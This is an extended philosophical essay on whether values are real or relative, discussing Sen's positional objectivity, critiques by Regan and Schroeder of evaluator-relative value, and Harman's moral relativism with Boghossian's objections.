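Rossi and Tappolet's treatment of disagreement also fits badly with Kirwin's account. When people disagree about value, at least one of them seems to be mistaken, and Rossi and Tappolet count this as evidence for realism. Kirwin defends realism in cases where nobody seems to be mistaken. Both arguments could be right about different values, theirs about admirable actions and Kirwin's about ice cream. But then realism about ice cream would need some support other than the appearance of error.

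Evolution presents a different difficulty. Natural selection favoured feelings that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those feelings also tracked facts about value that are independent of us. Rossi and Tappolet reply with a third-factor argument, in which one fact explains both why a belief is useful and why it is true. Fear is the easiest case, because the danger of a cliff explains both why it is useful to fear it and why that fear represents it correctly. It is harder to find such an explanation for our feelings about the beauty of a Rothko.

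### What more might be wanted?

In *Axiological Realism* (1996), Kupperman thought realism had better prospects for judgements about what is worth having or experiencing than for moral judgements. He relied on close descriptions of experiences such as delight and boredom. A delighted person seems to herself to be witnessing something's value. Having shown this, he asked "what more might be wanted?"

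Hatzimoysis (1997), in *Ontology and Axiology*, answers that we want an explanation of why values appear to us in this way. A realist has to show that the best explanation includes real values. Hatzimoysis offers one that doesn't:

1. Ana becomes aware of a thing's natural features, such as the colours and size of a painting.
2. This awareness gives her a positive attitude towards it.
3. She expresses the attitude in a sentence such as "The painting is beautiful".
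4. Because the sentence has the same form as "The painting is square", people can discuss its beauty as if it were one of the painting's features.
5. As they discuss it, they notice more of the painting and find subtler ways to express their attitudes.

Hatzimoysis's explanation accounts for most of what happened when Kirwin learned to like Rothko. She noticed features of the paintings that she had overlooked, the features moved her, and it seemed to her that she had discovered the paintings' value. On this explanation, she discovered something about the paint, and perhaps about herself, rather than the paintings' value.

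Kupperman might reply that it is simpler to trust experience unless we have a reason to doubt it. Hatzimoysis grants that an experience of value gives us some reason to believe in the value. But he separates three questions: whether we experience a thing as valuable, whether we are justified in believing that it is, and what it is for a thing to be valuable. A theory of how we access value answers only the first two. If desire gives us *knowledge* of value, then there is value, because nobody can know what isn't so. But a realist who says that desire gives us knowledge has already assumed that there is value to know, and a projectivist will deny that desire gives us knowledge.

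Oddie proposes a test, which he calls convexity, for whether a concept picks out a real property. If two shades are red, any shade between them is red too, so redness passes. "Red or blue" fails, because purple lies between red and blue and is neither. If goodness passed a test like this, it would be more than a list of unrelated things that we happen to like. Chappell objects that we can line up cases in so many ways that almost any moral concept will pass in one of them. The test would then show how widespread a property is, not whether it is real.

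Hatzimoysis's argument proves only that we can explain our experience without adding values to the natural world, not that there are no values. As with the story about Jane and the cat, someone who thinks beauty is a relation between a painting and its viewers could accept the whole explanation.

### Missing out

The realist view explains some things better than relational views do. If a Rothko is beautiful only in relation to people who respond to it, then before Kirwin responded she was not overlooking any beauty that it had for her. A relational theorist can say that the painting would be beautiful to her once she learned how to look, and that her life would be better for it. But people can learn to enjoy almost anything, including hold music. The realist can directly explain that learning to love Beethoven is a greater gain because there is more in his music to love.

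Realism also makes sense of our respect for values we can't appreciate. If Kirwin had an opera ticket that would be wasted on her, she would give it to someone who loves opera rather than throw it away. A relational theorist would do the same, because the opera is good for the other person. But Kirwin might also have a reason to learn about opera herself, even though it doesn't yet appeal to her, and she can describe this as a reason to find out what she is missing.

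The realist has to assume that values exist apart from anyone's responses, and that there are enough of them to match all the preferences we don't want to call mistakes. Kirwin says that her account will not persuade anyone who isn't already some sort of realist. The realist must also assume that feelings generally respond to these values, and that we can recognise when they don't. These assumptions are easier to accept for admiration and love than for liking a flavour.

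Even if feeling or desire gives some people better access to certain values, differences in access can't explain every difference in value. If Ben trained himself to love asparagus, he would still be allergic to it, so it would still be bad for him and harmless to Ana. Better access also doesn't fully explain what parents owe their children. Suppose Ana came to know a stranger's child as well as she knows her own daughter, and saw just as clearly how wonderful he was. Most people would think she still had a special reason to comfort her daughter first.

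## Can the same event be worse from one person's position than from another's?

Oddie would say that a child's pain only seems worse from her mother's perspective. In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen went further, suggesting that an event can *be* worse from one person's position than from another's, and that both people can be right about it. Such evaluator-relative value can seem to excuse bias, so it matters whether a judgement made from a position can be objective. Sen answers that question in a lecture, *Objectivity and Position* (1992), and in a 1993 article.

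### The moon from here

The moon looks small from Earth. This claim is about how the moon looks from a particular position, but anyone else in that position could confirm it. It is also consistent with what we know about the moon's mass, and with the moon having looked quite big to Neil Armstrong when he stepped onto it. Sen calls such claims positionally objective.

A position can be a state of knowledge as well as a place. Suppose Ben tosses a fair coin, sees that it is heads, and covers it before Ana can look. If Ana has to bet, she should treat the chance of heads as 50 per cent, and so should anyone who knows only what she knows. She would be foolish to follow a hunch instead, and she can't bet as if she had seen the coin.

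Sen contrasts positional objectivity with two marks of subjectivity, which he takes from a dictionary definition:

- **Mental manufacture:** the judgement comes from the person's own mind when it ought to come from observation. His example is an honest racist who is convinced that the members of some race have terrible defects of character, but has never tried to find out.
- **Person sensitivity:** the judgement depends on one person's peculiarities, so other people in the same position would not reach it.

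The remark about the moon has neither mark. "The salt is to the right of the pepper", said from Ana's chair, also has neither, although Dasgupta would call it subjective.

A trans-positional judgement combines what people observe from many positions. For example, astronomers can work out the size of the moon by comparing how it looks from two distant places on earth. Sen thinks that what Thomas Nagel called "the view from nowhere" must be a view of this kind, since nobody can observe anything from nowhere. But he doesn't claim that the views from different positions will always combine into one.

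The moon's appearance from here is only a piece of evidence about how big it is. But when Ana has to bet, she needs the answer from her own position. Sen thinks that in ethics, too, we often need the answer from a particular position.

### Othello and the bystander

In Shakespeare's play, Othello strangles his wife, Desdemona, because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. A bystander can look at her body and see a terrible crime, but Othello has to see a terrible crime that he committed. Sen says Othello "does not have the freedom" to view it as others can.

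Desdemona's death is worse from Othello's position because he killed her, and it would be worse even if he felt no remorse. It would also be worse in the same way for anyone else who had done what he did. In lectures published in 1985, Sen calls this latter condition authorship invariance, meaning that a valuation may vary with the position but not with who makes it from that position. Ben can therefore judge how bad the death is from Othello's position, just as he can work out the length of a rod in Ana's frame.

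Sen mainly wanted to answer an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to stop other people from killing two. Philosophers call such a prohibition a constraint. Constraints seem to refute consequentialism, because one killing is a better outcome than two. Sen replies that this objection assumes everyone must rank outcomes the same way, and he sees no reason why a consequentialist has to accept that.

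To see how the idea works, suppose that everyone accepts one rule. Each killing counts 1 against an outcome, except that it counts 3 from the position of the person who commits it. For any person s:

badness from s's position = 3 × (killings by s) + 1 × (killings by others)

Carl and Dora are each about to kill someone. Ana can stop them, but only by killing an innocent person herself. Ben is a bystander.

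| Position | Ana kills one person | Ana refuses, and Carl and Dora kill one each | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 3 | 2 | Ana's killing |
| Ben's | 1 | 2 | The two killings |
| Carl's | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | The two killings |

Ana ought to refuse, since the outcome in which she kills is worse from her position. Ben can still say that the outcome in which fewer people died was better from his. They don't contradict each other. Both applied the same rule to the same facts about who would kill whom, and each can calculate the other's total.

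It is hard to get this result without making value relative. Counting killings as worse than other deaths doesn't help, because there are killings on both sides of the comparison. If a killing by Ana counts 3 from everyone's position and a killing by Ben counts 1, then Ben ought to kill an innocent person if that were the only way to stop Ana from killing one. *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* (Schroeder 2007) makes this point with three potential murderers, Franz, Hans and Jens. Each of them ought not to murder even to stop the other two, so the explanation can't be that one man's murders are especially bad.

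The rule is too simple as it stands. If Ana could prevent four killings by committing one, the total from her position would be 3 if she killed and 4 if she didn't, so under the rule she ought to kill. Anyone who thinks the constraint is stricter than that needs a number larger than 3. Under the rule, Ana also ought to kill one person today if that were the only way to stop herself from killing two people next year, because the totals would be 3 and 6. To avoid this result, a defender has to make value relative to times as well as to people, as Suikkanen (2009) points out in *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-to*.

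The example shows that evaluator-relative value is consistent, but not that any outcome has it. A racist could propose that a person's pain counts 1 from the position of someone of the same race and 0 from the position of someone of another race. That is also a single rule that everyone could use to calculate everyone else's ranking.

### Everest and a broken leg

Regan, the follower of Moore who doubted that "for" adds anything to "good", was also one of Sen's first critics. His *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983) begins by rejecting the objection to Sen that a theory must be arbitrary if it requires two people to do different things in the same circumstances. If each of two fathers should favour his own child, one should help Tommy and the other should help John, but both should do the same thing in the sense that each should help his own child. A theory would be arbitrary if it required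 one man to value wilderness and another to ignore it when no difference between them explained why.

Regan is less convinced by Sen's analogy with Mount Everest, which can be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, with both facts being objective. Regan accepts this because we can explain it by the different patterns of light that reach the two places. But if Jones thinks it terrible that his son has broken his leg, and Smith thinks it a shame but not so bad, Regan sees no "two obviously different patterns of 'moral light'" to explain how both could be right. How Everest looks from the south is also distinct from our judgement that the look is beautiful, whereas Regan thinks that how bad the broken leg looks from the father's moral position just is the father's judgement.

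Sen could answer that a person's position can affect the value of an event even if nothing plays the role that light plays in vision. Othello caused Desdemona's death, which is as plain a fact as standing south of a mountain. But Regan argues that we understand how moving around a mountain changes the view, and don't understand in the same way how being a killer or a father changes the value of an event. He admits that this doesn't prove that the idea of value depending on position is incoherent.

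Regan's central argument is that evaluator-relative value can't explain why acts are right, which is what consequentialists want value to explain. Suppose Ana's neighbour could help either his son or Ana's daughter, and rightly helps his son. Regan considers three possible meanings of "good from his position".

1. It could mean that the neighbour may call the outcome good, without qualification, while Ana may call it bad. Ana then has to say that he acted rightly but produced the worse outcome. She can't explain why he was right by appealing to his evaluation, because she thinks it is mistaken.
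2. It could mean only that this is the outcome he ought to produce. But then its being good can't explain why he ought to produce it.
3. It could mean that the outcome is good relative to his position and not relative to hers, as Everest is beautiful from one side. Both of them can accept this. But if the neighbour knows how the outcomes rank from each position, why should he act on the ranking from his own?

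Regan thinks that Sen intends the third meaning. *Values, Reasons and Perspectives* (Thomas 1997) quotes Sen's reply that one of the roles in the situation is the agent's own, and that this "'closes' the relativised system". So the neighbour doesn't have to choose a position, because he already has one.

The coin shows why this reply is incomplete. Ana bets on the basis of her own information because she doesn't have Ben's. But the neighbour does know how things rank from Ana's position, so he needs a reason to set her ranking aside. "He's my son" sounds like an excellent reason. It seems to be a reason to help the boy, though, whether or not we add that helping him produces a better outcome from a father's position. Regan reports a related point that he thinks he owes to Derek Parfit: most parents who favour their own children would admit that a benefit to the neighbour's child is just as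 good. (Thomas amends Sen's view to fit this, keeping values the same for everyone and letting only reasons vary with position.)

Regan concedes that his argument against the third meaning is weaker than his other two, and that perhaps we shouldn't insist on such a complete explanation. He also thinks a satisfactory explanation of why good things are good would settle the dispute, but he says nobody has given one.

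### Bad advice and worse results

Regan also objects to how evaluator-relative theories would work in practice. If the neighbour asks Ana which child to help, the theory implies that he should help his son, but that she should tell him to help her daughter, because that outcome is better from her position. Ana therefore has to advise him to do what she knows is wrong for him. We could try to avoid this by adding a rule against lying, or by treating Ana's own lies as very bad from her position. Regan answers that the problem extends far beyond advice, since Ana would have the same incentive whenever she could influence what her neighbour does.

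His other example resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose that each parent counts benefits to their own child double. Ana can give her daughter a benefit of 2 or the neighbour's son a benefit of 3. The neighbour has the corresponding choice, and they can't make a deal. Whatever the neighbour does, Ana does better by her own ranking if she helps her daughter (2 × 2 = 4) than if she helps the boy (3). The same is true of the neighbour, so each child gets 2. If each parent had helped the other's child, each child would have got 3, which is better from both positions because it scores 9 rather than 6.

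A theory that told both parents to count the children equally would have avoided this. But the original prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with what is good *for* each prisoner in place of what is good from each position. Nobody concludes from it that a shorter sentence can't be good for one prisoner and not the other. The parents' case shows that people can do badly if each always aims at the best outcome from their own position. Regan himself blames the combination of relative value with the consequentialist demand that every act aim at the best outcome. Someone who accepts relative value but not that demand can tell Ana to give honest advice.

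### Is there such a thing as "good relative to Ana"?

Schroeder asks what evaluator-relative value has to do with value. He grants that a separate ranking for each person would give the right verdicts about killing, but he wants to know what those rankings rank.

A theory that ranks outcomes relative to each person can't rank them by what is good *for* that person. Ana may have to keep a promise even though doing so is very bad for her, and the theory can imply that she ought to keep it only if keeping it is better relative to her. Something can also be good for a thing that doesn't evaluate anything, as rain is good for trees. The phrase "from Ana's point of view" doesn't obviously help either, because in ordinary English something can be so from her point of view and still be false. On that reading, the theory would imply that Ana ought to refuse to kill because she is wrong about which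 outcome is worse.

If "good relative to" is a technical term, like "electron", whose meaning comes from the theory that uses it, then Schroeder says we could just as well use another word. He invents Agent-Relative Orangeology, the theory that everyone ought to bring about whatever is most orange relative to them. If "good relative to" has no meaning outside the theory, this is Sen's theory under another name. It no longer sounds attractive, so its appeal must have come from the ordinary meaning of "good".

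Part of that appeal is the thought that it can never be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Douglas Portmore had argued that evaluator relativity lets us keep both this thought and the constraint on killing, but Schroeder had already disputed this in *Not So Promising After All* (2006). People who find the thought compelling have in mind a single ranking of outcomes, and by Ben's ranking Ana produces the worse one. Similarly, an atheist could agree that "God exists" if "God" were the name of Schroeder's wristwatch, but he would still be an atheist.

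Schroeder also complains that the theory is less simple than it looks. A traditional list of forbidden acts includes murder once, whereas this theory needs a separate list for each person and an explanation of why the lists are so similar. The rule about killing answers this complaint because it generates everyone's ranking at once, but it gives the numbers no meaning.

Suikkanen tries to supply one by explaining value in terms of the attitudes it is fitting to have. An outcome is better relative to Ana if it is fitting for Ana to prefer it. It is better *simpliciter*, or without qualification, if it is fitting for an impartial spectator to prefer it. The spectator is imaginary, has no ties to anyone and takes no part in the events. Ben's row in the table is close to this spectator's ranking.

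The spectator avoids a problem that Schroeder found in an earlier version. If "good" meant "fitting for *everyone* to value", everyone, including Ana, should prefer the best outcome, so she would have to kill. On Suikkanen's account, the spectator should prefer one killing to two, but Ana should also take into account that she would commit the one killing. She can still care about what is best without qualification, but not so much that it always decides what she does.

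This gives "better relative to Ana" a clear sense, distinct from both "better" and "better for Ana". It also develops an idea that Regan mentioned and put aside. He said the closest he could come to understanding Sen was that a father *ought to care more* about his son's broken leg. The ranking also does not depend on what Ana actually prefers. Fritzson (2016) instead proposes that a person's own favourable and unfavourable attitudes determine the point of view relative to which something is good. On that proposal, Desdemona's death might be no worse from Othello's position than from anyone else's if he didn't mind having killed her, which is the opposite of what Sen wanted to say.

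However, Suikkanen's account relies on the idea of a fitting attitude, as McDowell's relied on merit. The natural explanation of why it is fitting for Ana to prefer the outcome in which two people die is that killing someone would be wrong. If that is the reason, the wrongness of killing explains the ranking, so the ranking can't explain why killing is wrong. This is a serious difficulty for a consequentialist. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an outcome can be worse from one position than from another, since that could be true whether the wrongness explains the ranking or the ranking explains the wrongness.

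### How much can a position include?

Sen himself raises a problem for positional objectivity. A terrified man sees a stranger with a rolled umbrella and takes it for a gun. If we describe his position only as facing a person with an umbrella in good light, his observation is not objective, because other people in that position would see an umbrella. But if we also include his terror and everything else that led him to see a gun, anyone in that position would see a gun too. If every observation has causes, we can describe every observer's position this way, and every illusion becomes positionally objective. Plato's Socrates got a similar result by treating the dreamer and the waker as different people.

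A prejudice can also be objective from a particular position. Sen imagines a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women lack the skills. If we specify a believer's education, social conditioning and tendency to conform in enough detail, the belief is objective from that position. But Sen argues that it is not objective from the position of *living in such a society*, because people can live there and reject it. A critic of the belief therefore doesn't have to come from outside the society.

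This is a good reply to someone who says that the belief is simply how things look from inside that society. But it leaves open how detailed a description may be, and Sen doesn't think there is a general answer. He regards this flexibility as part of his approach, because the right description depends on what we are trying to find out.

Describing people's positions in great detail helps explain what they believe. Sen reports that in 1944, after the Bengal famine, many widowers complained of being in "indifferent health", while hardly any widows did. At the time of his lecture, life expectancy was over 70 in the Indian state of Kerala and 57 in India as a whole, yet Kerala had the highest rate of reported illness in the country. Americans reported even more illness. Sen's explanation is that people with more education and better access to doctors are more likely to notice that they are ill.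 Such reports are too systematic to be personal whims, and we can understand them once we know the positions of the people who made them. But they don't show that Americans were the sickest of these groups, or that the widows were well.

We therefore have to distinguish between how things look from a position and how they are. The stranger had no gun, as the man can find out by looking more closely, but it will remain true that the umbrella looked like one to someone that frightened. Similarly, someone's upbringing can explain their belief about women's abilities without being evidence for it.

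This distinction is harder to apply to evaluator-relative value, because Sen claims that Desdemona's death *is* worse from Othello's position, not that it looks worse. One possible limit is that a position includes only what gives a person a reason for an evaluation, not what merely causes it. Having killed Desdemona gives Othello a reason to view her death differently than a bystander would. The frightened man's terror gives him no reason to think that he is looking at a gun. *"Positional Views" as the Cornerstone of Sen's Idea of Justice* interprets Sen as making sentiments, as well as information, relative to a position. That seems harmless if the position justifies the sentiment, as Othello's crime justifies remorse. It becomes a problem if the sentiment helps define the position, because a person could then justify any evaluation by citing the feelings that produced it.

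This limit excludes fears and conditioning, but not racial partiality, since a racist will say that belonging to the same race *is* a reason to care more about someone's pain. As with Oddie's comparison between desire and sight, we can distinguish his prejudice from a parent's concern only by making a moral judgement. We need such judgements to decide which relations belong in the description of a position, and whether a killing should count three or ten times as much from the killer's position. People with different moral principles may decide differently.

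## Can an act be wrong only relative to a moral framework?

People with different moral principles may judge the same killing differently. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that no one set of principles is correct for everybody. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he holds that an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, just as a thing moves only in relation to some background.

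In the notation used earlier, wrongness is W(x, M) rather than W(x), where x is an act and M is a framework. A framework is a set of moral demands, and for Harman it applies to a person only if that person has strong reasons to adhere to it. So he doesn't hold that an act is right whenever somebody thinks it is. Moral absolutism is the view that everyone has strong reasons to adhere to the same demands. Harman later described his relativism as a kind of moral realism, because he thought moralities are real much as languages are.

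### Different demands for different people

Everyone agrees that people in different situations have different duties. Someone who has borrowed ten dollars ought to repay it, while someone who has borrowed nothing has no such duty. Drivers ought to keep left in England and right in France. An absolutist can accept these differences because in each case a single principle explains the difference (pay your debts, or drive on the side that law and custom require). The relativism that Harman (1978) defends in *What is Moral Relativism?* requires that two people be subject to different moral demands without any deeper moral demand on both of them that explains why.

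He argues for it from two premises:

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of the facts, bad reasoning or a mental defect such as confusion.
2. Some people reject a demand that applies to others without any such failing, and they and the others share no deeper demand that would explain the difference.

To accept a demand, in Harman's sense, is to intend to act on it.

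Harman defends the first premise by contrasting morality with law. A law can apply to Ana even if she has no reason to obey it, for instance because it serves no purpose and nobody enforces it. But if she morally ought to do something, he thinks, she has a compelling reason to do it. He also thinks that a person has a compelling reason to do something only if sound reasoning, with full knowledge of the facts, could lead her to decide to do it.

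He offers two examples to support the second premise. Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi, a Native American people, suggested to him that they did not accept as strong a demand against making animals suffer as middle-class Americans did, and that this was not due to ignorance or irrationality. Harman also believed that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and are neither confused nor misinformed.

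An obvious objection is that such a difference can't be arbitrary. If the demand not to kill applies to Ana but not to the criminal, something about them must explain this, and the explanation seems to be a deeper principle that covers them both. Harman agrees there may be such a principle but says it need not be moral. It may only be the demand that people be rational. It is rational for Ana to accept the demand not to kill, given the demands and intentions she already has, but it is not rational for the criminal, given his.

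### The Martians

Harman used to ask his students to imagine that Martians land on earth and none of our weapons can hurt them. The Martians don't care about human beings at all and have no reason to refrain from harming us. Would it be wrong of them to harm us?

Harman describes three kinds of answer. Some students say it would not be wrong. Others say it would, but withdraw this when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to hold back. The rest insist that the Martians must have a moral reason, and explain that they thought he meant only reasons of self-interest. Harman takes this last answer as strong evidence that a student is not a relativist, and thinks that probably only a relativist would withdraw the judgment.

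The students who won't back down reject his description of the case. They think the victims' pain gives anyone a reason to stop, whether or not the Martians care about it. Michael Smith similarly suggested that relieving pain might count in favour of an act for every rational creature. People's reactions to the story therefore show whether they accept Harman's first premise, but the story gives those who reject it no reason to change their minds. Someone could also deny that wrongness and reasons are so closely connected, as Railton did when he replied to Mackie that a knave can knowingly act unjustly and still have no reason to stop.

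On Harman's view, we can still say that an attack by the Martians would be terrible for us, because what is good or bad for human beings doesn't depend on which demands the Martians accept. But he says it is always a misuse of language to judge an agent by a morality that the agent does not accept. We could describe a hired killer's work as a disaster for his victims, and do everything possible to stop him, but we could not properly say that it was wrong of him to kill them. Many people would rather reject one of Harman's premises than accept this.

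### Dreier's speaker

James Dreier defends a relativism that avoids this consequence by appealing to the speaker's moral outlook instead of the agent's. On his view, "wrong" works somewhat like "here", which picks out London when someone in London uses it and Lima when someone in Lima does, though the rule for using it is the same in both cities. Similarly, a fixed rule determines what "wrong" picks out based on the speaker's moral outlook.

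Dreier represents an outlook as a moral system that specifies, for every possible situation, which acts are wrong. So if cruelty is wrong in all circumstances according to Ana's outlook, she can truly say that it would be wrong even if she came to enjoy it, because her present outlook determines what she means by "wrong". In effect, Dreier's theory gives the word a rigid reading of the kind philosophers have proposed for "good".

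Dreier's main reason for the theory is that moral judgement seems to have a built-in connection with motivation. If Ben sincerely says that lying is wrong, we expect him to be at least somewhat reluctant to lie. Dreier can explain this because, on his theory, when Ben calls lying wrong, he is saying that it is wrong by the outlook that already motivates him.

The two theories judge the Martians' attack differently. For Harman, the attack isn't wrong of them, because they have no reason to refrain. For Dreier, Ana can truly call the attack wrong, because her own outlook condemns it, but a Martian who says "There is nothing wrong with it" also speaks truly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) calls a theory "agent relativism" if the relevant framework is that of the person acting, and "appraiser relativism" if it is that of the person judging. Harman combines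 the two, since he requires the speaker, the audience and the agent all to accept the framework.

Thinking machines could raise questions like those about the Martians. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes the ethics that designers build into a system from the system's own ethics. To have its own ethics, a system would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu thinks that relativism, among other theories, might help us understand such an ethics, though versions philosophers devised for human beings may need substantial changes.

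People sometimes say that designers project their values into a product, meaning that the designers shape how it behaves. Designers can do this without projecting in Hume's sense, which would involve mistaking their own feelings for features of the product.

### What people mean and what makes it true

Paul Boghossian has criticised Harman's relativism in several papers. In *What is Relativism?* he goes through the claims a relativist might be making, starting with one about meaning. Someone who says that the salt is to the left of the pepper knows that this depends on where one stands, and would add "from here" if asked. But someone who says that it was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car doesn't normally intend this as short for a remark about a moral code. Dreier could reply that people often follow rules of language that they can't state. Still, most speakers would probably protest if told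 that by "wrong" they had only ever meant "wrong by my own outlook".

Harman proposed instead to keep the meaning of moral judgements and change the conditions under which we count them as true. Before Galileo, people noticed how things moved relative to some background, usually the ground, without having frames of reference in mind. So if a farmer in 1600 said that a cart was moving, Harman would count him right as long as it was moving relative to that background. Harman thought it "mean-spirited" to say that our ancestors were constantly wrong. He would likewise count a moral judgement as true if it is correct relative to the speaker's own framework.

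Boghossian replies that the farmer is still making a mistake, though a different one, because he doesn't know what would make his own statement true. The method could also make almost any mistaken claim count as true. People used to say that the soul leaves the body at death. We could count this as true whenever somebody permanently loses consciousness, but that isn't what they were saying.

Stephen Stich's simpler complaint, in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, was that he didn't know what "assigning truth conditions" to a judgement was supposed to achieve, and that his grandmother wouldn't know either. Harman answered that grandmothers are quite good at telling whether somebody is right about what is moving. As a truce, he also suggested that there may be one property that an absolutist's moral judgements never have, and another that they have when they are correct relative to the absolutist's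 framework. The two sides would then disagree only about which property should be called "truth".

That dispute matters less than it may seem, because Harman and Boghossian agree that relativism is first of all a claim about the world. If nothing is absolutely wrong, and people have been talking about absolute wrongness, relativists should recommend that we talk about something else. Boghossian concludes that relativism has to be a proposal to replace claims such as "Stealing is wrong" with claims such as "Stealing is wrong relative to M". We then need to know what M is.

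### What is a framework made of?

A moral framework M is most naturally understood as a set of general propositions, such as "Stealing is wrong" and "Promises are binding". An act is then wrong relative to M if M entails that it is wrong. But "Stealing is wrong" is just as absolute as "It was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car". If the relativist holds that the claim about Paul is untrue because nothing is absolutely wrong, they must also hold that the general claim and all others of that kind in M are untrue.

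Boghossian argues that this is a problem for the relativist whichever way the propositions fail to be true. If they are false, it is hard to see how anyone who believed this could go on living by them, or why she should prefer one set of false propositions to another. We can say that Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street according to Conan Doyle's stories, but we don't act as if the stories were true. And if it is false that slavery is forbidden, it seems to follow that slavery is permitted, which would be an absolute moral truth of the kind the relativist wanted to avoid.

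Suppose instead that the propositions are incomplete, like "Tom is taller than". An incomplete proposition can't entail anything about Paul. To complete "Stealing is wrong", we would have to add "relative to M", but M consists of this sentence and others like it, all of which need completing in the same way, so we would never find out what M forbids.

Claims about relative motion avoid this problem. "The Earth moves relative to the Sun" relates two bodies and does not contain the claim that the Earth moves absolutely. But "M entails that stealing is wrong", where M is a moral framework, contains the claim that stealing is wrong, which the relativist has just rejected.

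The other possibility is that M consists of imperatives, such as "Don't steal!" This is closer to what Harman had in mind, since he speaks of demands and of intending to act on them. An imperative can't be false, so we can follow one without believing a falsehood. Boghossian has several objections to this version too:

- Nothing in the words "Don't steal!" makes the imperative a moral one rather than a piece of prudent advice.
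- Imperatives require things, so they can't express the part of a morality that merely permits them.
- People state their moral codes in sentences like "Stealing is wrong". If that sentence is really an imperative, then "It was wrong of Paul to steal Mark's car" should be one too. But an imperative makes no claim, so it makes no false claim that a relativist would need to replace.

A relativist can answer most of this by distinguishing the demands people live by from the sentences they use to try to describe them. Harman compared moralities to games, whose players are disposed to act in certain ways but often can't state all the rules. "Stealing is wrong" could then be a mistaken absolute claim, even though the demand behind it is not a claim.

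Boghossian himself later supplied much of what this answer needs in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, which defends Harman against Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva. They had argued that people could not agree on a morality unless they already knew what "good" and "evil" meant and how to apply them. Boghossian replies that a society can establish a norm without words, by punishing people who do a certain thing, teaching children not to do it and encouraging resentment towards anyone who does. He adds that the core of the concept "wrong" is its connection with criticism, blame and resentment. This suggests that an imperative could be moral because people enforce it with blame and resentment and not just with advice.

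Permission is harder, but perhaps manageable. We could say that a framework permits whatever it does not forbid. This misses a difference between a community that has considered eating meat and decided to allow it, and one that has never considered the question, but a relativist could probably accept that.

### Why nobody is a relativist about witches

In *The Maze of Moral Relativism*, Boghossian (2011) asks whether morality is more like witchcraft or simultaneity. When people stopped believing in witches, they stopped seriously calling anyone a witch, rather than concluding that women are witches only relative to a belief system. Physicists who gave up absolute simultaneity kept the word but made it relative to a frame of reference.

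He thinks the difference depends on whether something can serve the old idea's purpose. Simultaneity relative to a frame can, since two church clocks can strike noon together relative to the ground, and people can use this to meet for lunch. But being a witch according to the people of Salem is a fact about what those people believed, not a way of being a witch.

Boghossian argues that calling an act wrong relative to a code only describes the code. "Eating beef is wrong" is a prescription, but someone can accept that the Hindu code forbids beef and still see no reason to avoid it. He concludes that if nothing is absolutely wrong, we should give up the word "wrong", as we gave up "witch", and that relativism is therefore nihilism.

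The problem with making wrongness relative to a moral framework also arises for subjects that have nothing to do with what people ought to do. Boghossian points out in *Relativism about Morality* that we also can't rescue phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, by saying that it exists relative to a theory. In both cases, we would be relativising to somebody's *conception* of the subject, and so would be talking about what people think instead of about the world. Simultaneity, by contrast, is relative to a frame of reference, which is a state of motion rather than an opinion about simultaneity.

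Harman had considered whether to abandon moral words or revise them. People stop using a racist term when they discover that it rests on a false presupposition, whereas Einstein kept the word "simultaneous" and changed its use. Harman thought it clearly better to treat moral words as Einstein treated "simultaneous". He could add that wrongness relative to a framework does serve a purpose, because a framework in his sense is a set of demands that a person has strong reasons to follow, not just the content of a code. An outsider who learns that the Hindu code forbids beef learns something about Hindus, but someone who lives by that code also learns what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly replies that "right for us" can guide action when one member of a group says it to another.

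Boghossian anticipates this, and says that if Ana adds "and I accept this code" to a statement about what the code forbids, she has only added a description of her own mind. But a description can still guide people. Even people who hate dogs can accept that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, and that fact gives an owner who cares about their dog a reason to put the chocolate away. In Harman's theory, accepting a demand plays a role similar to the owner's concern. Wrongness relative to a framework could then guide people who accept the framework, which is part of what wrongness was supposed to do. But it would have no hold on anyone else, and the hold on those other people was what mattered most to Mackie.

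Even this limited reply relies on something absolute, because Harman explains why different demands apply to different people by saying that everyone should be rational. Boghossian argues that facts about what it is rational to believe are absolute facts about what people ought to do. He also thinks that nobody can argue against such facts without contradiction, since anyone who says we should reject them because of an argument is making a claim about what it is rational to believe. If Harman was drawn to relativism because absolute "oughts" seem mysterious, his view still includes at least one of them.

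His view then resembles our attitude to table manners. Boghossian observes that a guest ought not to slurp noodles at Buckingham Palace but ought to slurp them in Xi'an, where hosts take it as a sign of enjoyment. The absolute norm that we ought not to offend our hosts if we can help it explains both. Boghossian accepts this sort of relativism but doubts that anyone can extend it to all of morality. Once we admit one absolute moral norm, ordinary moral reasoning will lead us to others, such as a norm against abusing children. Harman is better able to resist this argument, because the norm he applies to everyone is not a moral one. But if Smith is right that reason itself requires us to relieve pain, even a demand to be rational would have moral consequences for the criminal.

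### Can a community be wrong about its own framework?

Suppose one of a community's most basic moral demands is not to make animals suffer needlessly. Everyone there thinks their way of keeping hens is fine, because nobody has noticed that it makes the hens suffer needlessly. If a moral framework consists of people's most basic demands, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a relativist might say, the practice is wrong relative to the community's framework. On this view, relative wrongness doesn't depend on what the members judge to be wrong, so they can discover that they were mistaken, just as Ben can discover that he has misread his tape measure.

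Wrongness relative to a moral framework depends on minds, because the framework's demands apply to people only if they accept them or are disposed to. Moral frameworks differ in this way from frames of reference. An empty spaceship can define a frame of reference, but if nobody had intentions or feelings, there would be no moral demands for an act to violate.

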